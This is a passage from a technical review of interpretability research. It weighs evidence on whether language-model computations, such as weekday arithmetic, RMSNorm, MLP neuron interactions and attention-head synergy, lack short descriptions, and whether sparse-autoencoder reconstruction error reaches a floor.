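No experiment has shown that a large language model adds days by rotating along the weekday circle, and in Llama 3.1 8B the evidence is against it. The circle still matters as a way of encoding the input. Mistral may work differently, since Feucht and colleagues studied only one model. They also didn't examine how Llama converts 14 to February. But the addition itself can be described briefly in terms of numbers instead of weekdays or months.

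### The space between the days

Even the claim that the weekday circle is irreducible is weaker than it first appeared. It depends partly on whether the model represents anything between the seven days. Engels and colleagues' evidence that it does was that phrases such as "very late" moved the representation of a day towards that of the next day.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts but found them small. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change outside the plane of the circle shifted it by one to two hours. The model therefore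 represents the time of day mainly outside that plane.

Prompts that express uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. They moved the activation towards the centre, along the line for one of the two days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle works more like seven separate states than like a continuous ring. If so, one of seven labels and a strength would describe the activation adequately. They tested only days of the week, and a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might behave differently.

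### RMSNorm's divisor

RMSNorm is the clearest case of a computation that is both dense and joint, because it acts on every token and each number it outputs depends on every number in the vector. The weekday circle, by contrast, matters only when a text mentions a day.

Write yᵢ for the normalised value of the entry xᵢ, so that yᵢ = xᵢ/r, where r is the root mean square of all d entries. A small increase in a different entry xⱼ changes yᵢ at the rate

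−yᵢyⱼ/(d·r)

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries per vector, so there are about 5.3 million such influences of one entry on another, but the formula gives all of them from the 2,304 normalised values and r. The influences are usually weak. A typical normalised value is about 1 in size, so another entry has about 1/2,304 as much influence on yᵢ as xᵢ does. Only unusually large entries have much more influence.

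The divisor is just as easy to describe. Each entry adds its own square to a running total, and only that total affects the result. The same is true in any set of perpendicular directions, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. But it isn't true of SAE latents, whose directions overlap. If a and b are the contributions of two latents, then

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2a·b

The last term depends on both latents. With 50 active latents, the sum has 1,225 such terms, so the divisor looks entangled when written in an SAE's dictionary, even though it is a plain sum in perpendicular coordinates.

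Bushnaq and colleagues expect RMSNorm to be fairly easy to understand because, although nonlinear, it can express only a narrow range of functions. This fits the experiments by Baroni and colleagues, in which GPT-2 models still worked with a constant divisor after brief retraining. RMSNorm can't be split into independent effects on each entry, but it has a short and exact description.

### Parts that meet at one neuron

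MLPs are a more serious candidate because each neuron applies a nonlinearity to the sum of contributions from many parts. Suppose a neuron receives contributions a and b and outputs ReLU(a + b − 1). If a is 0, raising b from 0 to 1 has no effect. If a is 1, the same change raises the output by 1. The effect of b depends on a, and with hundreds of contributions, the effect of each could depend on all the others.

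Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary estimate of how common such interactions are in the small language model they decomposed. They took pairs of subcomponents from the matrix that feeds an MLP's neurons and computed

I(c, c′) = weight overlap × activation overlap

The weight overlap is large if c′ writes strongly to the same neurons as c. The activation overlap is large if c′ is important and strongly active on the same tokens as c. Both overlaps are relative to c, so a subcomponent's score with itself is 1. Suppose c and c′ each write to two neurons with equal weight and share one of them, so the weight overlap is 0.5. If c′ is as active as c on 10% of the tokens where c is important, and unimportant on the rest, the score is 0.05. If c′ is important and as active as c on all of those tokens, the score is 0.5.

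In the first MLP, most scores were far below 1. Many of the large scores were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. Bushnaq and colleagues also expect few interactions on theoretical grounds. If two unrelated circuits, such as one for the location of the Eiffel Tower and one for adding months, interacted at the same neurons, they would corrupt each other's results, so training should keep them apart. Layer 1 had many more interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues see as a further sign that its decomposition is somewhat pathological.

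An interaction can have a high score without being complicated. If a dense subcomponent always adds 5 to a neuron's input, and the other contributions never total less than −5, the ReLU never cuts anything off, so all the contributions add up. More generally, a subcomponent that adds the same amount on every token only shifts the neuron's threshold. It could also be a mistake to dismiss interactions with low scores, since many of them could matter jointly.

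Bushnaq and colleagues stress that the score is crude and doesn't measure how much an interaction affects the model's output. They can't rule out that some interactions are inherently very complicated. It remains an open question whether trained language models contain this kind of inseparable computation.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

A related case comes from a network small enough to understand almost completely. It has 50 ReLU neurons and must output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any one time. If each neuron computed one function, the network could compute only 50 of the 100. Shi and colleagues report that Braun and colleagues trained such a network, found that its loss was lower than with one neuron per function, and concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

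Bhagat and colleagues disputed this conclusion. The network had a residual connection, which carried the inputs past the neurons to the output. They showed that this connection, combined with the way the network embedded its inputs, had changed the task from computing ReLU(f) to computing

ReLU(f) + Mf

Here f is the list of inputs, and the matrix M mixes a little of each input into the other outputs. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network's advantage over the simple solution disappeared, so the advantage apparently came from fitting the mixing term. Their curves come from single runs, and they didn't work out the full mechanism.

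Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network computed half the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. The fourth power penalises large errors much more heavily, as an example with two functions shows:

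| Errors on the two functions | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.82 |

In the trained network, each function uses 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron contributes to 10 to 12 functions. An input is positive only 1% of the time, so a neuron is strongly active about ten times as often as any one function uses it. The network can't be split neuron by neuron, because no neuron contributes to only one function.

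The computation does split by function. Each function has its own set of neurons, which identifies it like a code word. For every pair of functions with the same number of neurons, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values that an input produced on one function's neurons and placed them on the other's. The strongest output always belonged to the function whose neurons received the values.

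Once the code words are known, three numbers can replace the network's 10,000 weights: the input weight for neurons in a function's code word, the input weight for all other neurons, and the scale of the output. A standard matrix formula then gives the output weights. This version's loss is 1.13 times the trained network's, compared with 28 times for computing only half the functions. A regular code designed by hand did equally well, so the choice of code words hardly matters. The remaining difference in loss comes from variations in the weights that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand.

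The result shows that when many functions share neurons, the computation can still have a short description. However, it concerns one layer and very simple functions, and it doesn't show that language models use such codes.

### Synergy between attention heads

Some researchers instead use information theory to look for joint computation. Riedl and Rosas argue that claims that a whole is more than its parts should be based on synergy, the information that several sources carry only together. Their main example from inside language models is *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026).

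Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had models generate 100-token responses and recorded the length of each attention head's output vector at each token. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much synergy and redundancy the two series carried forward over time. They averaged the results for each head and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

In several model families, heads in the middle layers ranked as more synergistic than those in early and late layers. In Pythia 1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Switching off heads in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random or redundant heads.

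These interventions show that the heads are important, but not that they are inseparable from others. Removing a head that alone supplied a fact needed by every later layer would also do great damage.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Riedl and Rosas use the common rule that sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source amounts. Suppose two heads hold independent random bits and each keeps its own bit for the next token. Each head carries 1 bit about the pair's next state, and together they carry 2. The rule counts 1 bit as redundant, which leaves 1 bit of synergy even though the heads have combined nothing. If redundancy is set to zero because the heads share nothing, synergy is also zero. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use a more detailed decomposition, but it depends on the same rule and may have the same problem. Riedl and Rosas note that the rule gives an upper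 bound on redundancy. It therefore also gives an upper bound on synergy, because synergy rises with redundancy when the single-source and joint amounts are fixed.

Recording only the length of a head's output vector discards its direction, which determines most of the content the head writes. Two heads could write entirely different content while the lengths of their outputs rose and fell together.

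Riedl and Rosas also acknowledge that the scores cover only pairs. The scores would therefore miss the synergy in the XOR of three random bits. A pair with genuine synergy may still be easy to describe, as the XOR of two bits is. High pairwise scores can suggest which heads to study together, but they don't establish that the heads' computation is inseparable.

### What a positive demonstration would require

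None of these candidates is known to lack a short description. Only those that nobody has fully described remain open. They include the interactions at MLP neurons in language models, Llama's conversion of sums into months, and perhaps the context-binding latents in Gemma 2 2B.

If one method fails to split a computation, that is weak evidence that it can't be split. A researcher who looked only for a circle of months in layer 18 of Llama would have found no clear mechanism, even though a few neurons were performing ordinary addition there. To show that a computation can't be split, a researcher would have to specify the allowed parts, how they combine and how much error is acceptable, and then rule out every short description that meets those terms. If the researcher relied on a search instead of a proof, the same search should also find the parts of a similarly sized network whose parts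 are already known. The researcher would also have to intervene on the model to confirm that it uses the computation.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, give such a proof for a simpler problem, computing many ANDs of pairs of inputs. Apart from a constant factor, a network design that can handle any list of m such ANDs needs at least m log₂ m bits of parameters, or about 133,000 bits for 10,000 ANDs. This limit applies to any compression that preserves the network's accuracy. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the result as an exponential gap between the number of features an activation can store and the number of computations a network of the same size can perform.

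But even this proof doesn't establish inseparability. Roughly that many bits are needed to record which inputs each AND uses, and that record, though long, is easy to divide because it is a list of separate entries.

Researchers could show that a computation can't be divided by measuring how much information its parts have to exchange. If RMSNorm's vector is cut in half, each half needs only one number from the other, the other half's sum of squares. In the angle formulas, the starting day contributes only two numbers. In a strong candidate, any two large groups that the computation was divided into would have to exchange almost everything they contain. None of the language-model studies discussed here has measured this.

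## Whether unexplained error approaches a floor

Larger sparse dictionaries leave less error than smaller ones, but if part of a network's activity has no sparse description, the error should stop falling at some point as dictionaries grow. Such a floor would be more general evidence than any single candidate computation, because the error includes everything the dictionaries miss.

### A power law plus a constant

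Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on models from the GPT-4 family. They measured squared error as a share of the error that results from always predicting the average activation. For n latents, with k active on each token, they fitted

L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−a(k)) + B(k)

The first term is a power law, which shrinks as the dictionary grows. The constant B(k) does not depend on the dictionary's size. Their published coefficients give these values:

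| Active latents k | Exponent a | Error with 131,000 latents | Error with 16.8 million latents | Constant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Gao and colleagues had not expected their formula to need a constant term, but adding one made the fit substantially better. The value of this term falls very slowly as k rises. The formula applies only when k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial once k approaches the number of dimensions.

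*The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that this law comes from a single layer, five sixths of the way through the network. It describes the constant as variance that no dictionary can capture at a given L0. That is a much stronger statement than the fit supports. To get from the fitted constant to a real floor of any kind, one has to assume that:

1. training found nearly the best dictionary at each size;
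2. the curve keeps its shape beyond the largest dictionary tested;
3. the limit comes from the activations, and not from the encoder or the training data;
4. no other kind of short description would do better.

Gao and colleagues trained most of their SAEs until the error stopped improving, but doing so for the largest, with 16 million latents, would have taken too much compute. Extrapolating the curve is a bigger problem, because the best possible error at a fixed k has no floor above zero if the dictionary can grow without limit. With enough latents, one of them points almost exactly along any given activation and can rebuild it alone. Gao and colleagues call such a dictionary uninteresting because it has no structure. It would also need more than 10³⁸⁰ latents to rebuild randomly directed vectors in 768 dimensions with an error of 10%, using one latent per vector.

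So the constant can only describe dictionaries of a size that somebody might build, and over that range a slow decline can pass for a constant. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, with k at 32. The error still followed a power law, but with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 small. Suppose a network's activations contain a structured part and an unstructured part whose errors fall at these two rates:

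| Growth of the dictionary | Structured error | Unstructured error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 64 times | 0.102 | 0.169 | 0.271 |
| 4,096 times | 0.035 | 0.143 | 0.178 |
| a trillion times | 0.0002 | 0.066 | 0.066 |

A power law plus a constant of 0.114 passes exactly through the first three totals. But the true error has no floor, and in the last row it is well below 0.114.

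### How much of the error a linear map can predict

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the error vector, x − x̂, from the activation x with a linear map.

This test is useful because different causes of error should produce different patterns in the error. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for chess, and the network's chess direction is perpendicular to everything the dictionary represents. The error then contains exactly the chess part of x, which a fixed projection recovers. A linear map can therefore predict errors from missing features of this kind.

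A latent's threshold, by contrast, can produce nonlinear error even when the network represents a variable along one straight line. In the earlier example of a normally distributed variable represented by two opposite latents, a threshold of 1 lost 20% of the variance. The best linear prediction recovers only a fifth of that loss, so the other four fifths counts as nonlinear error.

Engels and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the linear maps on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others. Depending on the SAE, the maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. A separate linear prediction explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. They summarize these results by saying that about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length are predictable.

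Shi and colleagues caution that the first figure is an average over coordinates and may differ from the predictable share of the total error. For example, suppose one coordinate of the error has a variance of 9 and is 20% predictable, while another has a variance of 1 and is 80% predictable. The average is 50%, but the map predicts only 26% of the total variance.

More importantly, in a middle layer of each Gemma model, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. In other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat, but there were too few SAEs to be sure. Larger SAEs also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

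For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 near 60, the fitted share of unexplained variance is

0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

This gives an unexplained error of 31% for 16,000 latents, 25% for 131,000 and 22% for a million. At a million latents, the constant makes up about 85% of the error. The constant is also larger than the nonlinear part, so the extrapolation implies that some linearly predictable error remains however large the dictionary becomes.

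At k = 60, Gao and colleagues' formula gives a constant of 0.189 for the GPT-4 family, almost the same as for Gemma. This may be a coincidence, since the models and SAE designs differ and the exponents (0.19 and 0.32) are far apart.

### Whether the nonlinear part is a different kind of error

If the nonlinear part of the error consisted of ordinary features that the SAE had not yet learned, a new SAE should be able to learn them. Engels and colleagues chose an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part. Its latents also scored about five percentage points lower on automated measures of interpretability.

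Another test used the squared length of each part of the error. If a vector is a sum of perpendicular on-off features, a linear map can predict its squared length exactly. For example, two features of sizes 2 and 3 contribute 4 and 9 whenever they are on. Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the nonlinear error was clearly harder to predict than that of the linear error.

These results match the direction Engels and colleagues expected, but they don't establish a difference in kind. The gap is only five points, and the new SAE still explained 41% of the supposedly unlearnable part. The length test can also miss always-present variables. If a variable is distributed symmetrically around zero, its square has no linear relation to its value, so the variable fails the test even when it lies along a single direction.

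To test whether the nonlinear error affects the network's output, Engels and colleagues replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with SAE reconstructions, which made next-token predictions worse. They then added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear part. At least some of the nonlinear error therefore affects the network's predictions.

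### Rare features, noise, dense structure and weak encoders

Features too rare to earn a latent are the least troubling explanation for the remaining error, since a larger dictionary would eventually include them. They fit the linear part well. They could also make progress very slow, because a dictionary may spend its extra latents on common features instead. Michaud and colleagues model this with two exponents. The frequency of the i-th commonest feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the error on any one feature falls as m^−β when the SAE gives it m latents. If β is smaller than α, the number of features discovered grows more slowly than the dictionary:

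features discovered ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

Here N is the number of latents. With α at 0.4 and β at 0.05, a dictionary 16 times as large finds eight times as many features, but the total error falls by only about 13%. The error in this model approaches zero, but it would look nearly flat over the range researchers can test.

Gao and colleagues themselves suggested unstructured noise as an explanation for the constant. Shi and colleagues cite the Gaussian experiment as support and report its exponents correctly. The experiment shows how noise would affect the curve, but it doesn't show that a language model's activations contain any. A network computes its activations deterministically from the text, so "noise" can only mean variation with no structure that the dictionary can use. That variation might still have a simple description in other terms.

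Engels and colleagues propose a dense component beside the sparse one:

x = sparse sum of features + Dense(x)

Dense(x) stands for anything that a small set of directions cannot represent. The SAE's error has three sources: features it has not learned, the dense component, and inaccuracies it introduces in the features it has learned. Engels and colleagues conjecture that unlearned features and the dense component make up most of the linear error, while introduced inaccuracies make up most of the nonlinear error. On this account, the part of the error that stays constant as dictionaries grow comes largely from the SAE.

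They checked the conjecture on artificial activations built from an SAE's own latents, where they could control each source of error. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise they added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise they added to the reconstructions. The method failed when they built the activations from random directions instead, so it depends on how the network arranges its features. It also assumes that a linear map can't predict any of the introduced error. In the threshold example, a linear map could predict a fifth of that error, and the method would wrongly count this fifth as dense structure or missing features.

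Position and confidence would not normally be part of Dense(x), because a few directions are enough to represent them. A constant error is therefore poor evidence about such variables, which SAEs often represent with dense latents.

The encoder could also cause some of the unexplained error, because it has to choose the active latents in a single step. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that adds latents one at a time, using the same number of active latents. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. A weak encoder alone therefore doesn't explain the nonlinear error, unless a better search than the greedy one would have found much better combinations. The limit on active latents could still explain it, because an SAE that can use only 60 latents has to drop many small values,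 and a better encoder only improves the choice of which to drop.

Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error from SAEs on the components that feed into the layer. Each SAE predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so part of what looks unstructured in one layer can be described in terms of earlier computation.

### What changes when the training data change

If the floor were a property of the activations, it should not depend on the text used to train the dictionary. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs trained on general text, which Engels and colleagues had also used.

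The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than the general SAEs at every sparsity level compared. Their error was smaller, and a linear map predicted less of it. The general SAEs therefore leave out much medical content that a sparse dictionary could have represented, which supports the rare-feature explanation.

The nonlinear part did not improve in the same way. O'Neill and colleagues report that the nonlinear measure was higher for the medical SAEs and describe the remaining error as smaller but more purely nonlinear. This fits Engels and colleagues' view that better coverage of features removes mainly linear error.

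The experiment by O'Neill and colleagues shows that sparse dictionaries can describe at least some of a general-purpose SAE's error. It doesn't show that specialised training lowers the floor for language in general. Medical text probably involves fewer features than all text does, so a dictionary of the same size can cover a larger share of them. The researchers also allowed more active latents in their larger dictionaries, so their results don't show how the error changes with size alone.

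### How a high score can hide a large error

All these comparisons use the share of variance explained, which gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. The same dominant direction that makes important latents differ between training runs can also make this score nearly meaningless.

Let w₁ be the share of variance along the first principal component. If the SAE leaves a share e₁ unexplained along that direction and a share e₂ unexplained everywhere else, the total unexplained share is

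e = w₁e₁ + (1 − w₁)e₂

SAEs usually rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, so e₁ is close to zero and

e₂ ≈ e / (1 − w₁)

If w₁ is 0.99, for example, an SAE that explains 99.8% of the variance has missed 20% of everything outside the dominant direction.

Delisle and Tan found that this approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in the models they measured. Their most extreme case is Qwen 2.5 7B, where the factor 1/(1 − w₁) is about 890. The SAEs for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance not counted in w₁. In GPT-2, SAEs that explained 99.5% of the total variance failed to explain about 14% of the variance not counted in w₁.

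This weighting could hide a floor completely. If the unexplained error in Qwen's activations outside the dominant direction had a floor of 20%, it would contribute only about 0.02% to the total, and a curve fitted to the total might appear to approach zero.

The fits by Gao and colleagues and by Engels and colleagues are probably not distorted in this way. In Gemma Scope and in OpenAI's public SAEs for GPT-2, the error outside the dominant direction is only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total error. OpenAI's SAEs are unaffected because they rescale every activation to the same length before encoding it. Without the rescaling, the ratio for one of these SAEs would be 10.9.

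Even by the corrected score, Delisle and Tan's SAEs with 64 active latents left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Handling that direction separately reduced this error by 33.9% in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models. The SAEs had only four latents per dimension, so these results are weak evidence of where the error would level off with larger dictionaries.

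Even a corrected score measures variance, and a network may depend heavily on a component that accounts for little of the variance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a small component, with about 6% to 7% of the variance, and a large remainder. Swapping the small component for another concept's put that concept among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. An SAE could therefore reconstruct 93% of such a vector's variance and still lose most of what matters for the task.

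Scores based on the model's output can also mislead. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE reduces GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, yet it recovers 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

### Three kinds of floor

The word "floor" can refer to limits of very different strength:

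- **A floor for one method** is the error that a particular SAE design approaches as its dictionary grows, with the training procedure, data and L0 held fixed.
- **A floor for all sparse dictionaries of a stated kind** is the lowest error that any dictionary with n latents and k active ones could reach, however researchers found it.
- **A floor for any short description** is the lowest error that any description below a stated length could reach, whatever parts and operations it used.

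The published curves cover only one method, and any floor has to be extrapolated from them. Changing the encoder or the training data lowered the total error, so the original SAEs had not reached the lowest achievable error. The best evidence for such a floor is that the nonlinear part of the error persisted in two middle layers, but the evidence from other layers is weaker.

Training an SAE shows that its error is achievable, but a better dictionary of the same kind might always exist. Establishing a floor requires an argument that no such dictionary could do better.

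A minimum error can be derived for Gaussian noise. If a dictionary has about a million (2²⁰) latents in 768 dimensions and 32 can be active at once, there are about 2⁵²² ways to choose the active latents. Each choice can reconstruct only vectors in one 32-dimensional subspace. A randomly directed vector is so unlikely to lie near any given subspace that even this many choices leave an average error of at least about 32%. No encoder or training method can avoid this limit, although a larger dictionary lowers it. None of these studies derives a comparable limit for the activations of a language model. That would require knowing how the activations are distributed, which is much of what researchers are trying to find out.

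Even a proof of that kind would leave open whether a short description exists. A short computer program can generate numbers that look like Gaussian noise, and it would reproduce them exactly where a sparse dictionary would fail. Similarly, any language model's weights and input text determine each activation exactly, however badly an SAE reconstructs it. The relevant comparison is with descriptions much shorter than the weights, but none of the experiments on SAE error measures the length of any alternative description.

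The same asymmetry applies to methods that split weights. The loss that remains when a model runs with only its important subcomponents measures the error of one decomposition, and a different decomposition of the same network might have a smaller error.
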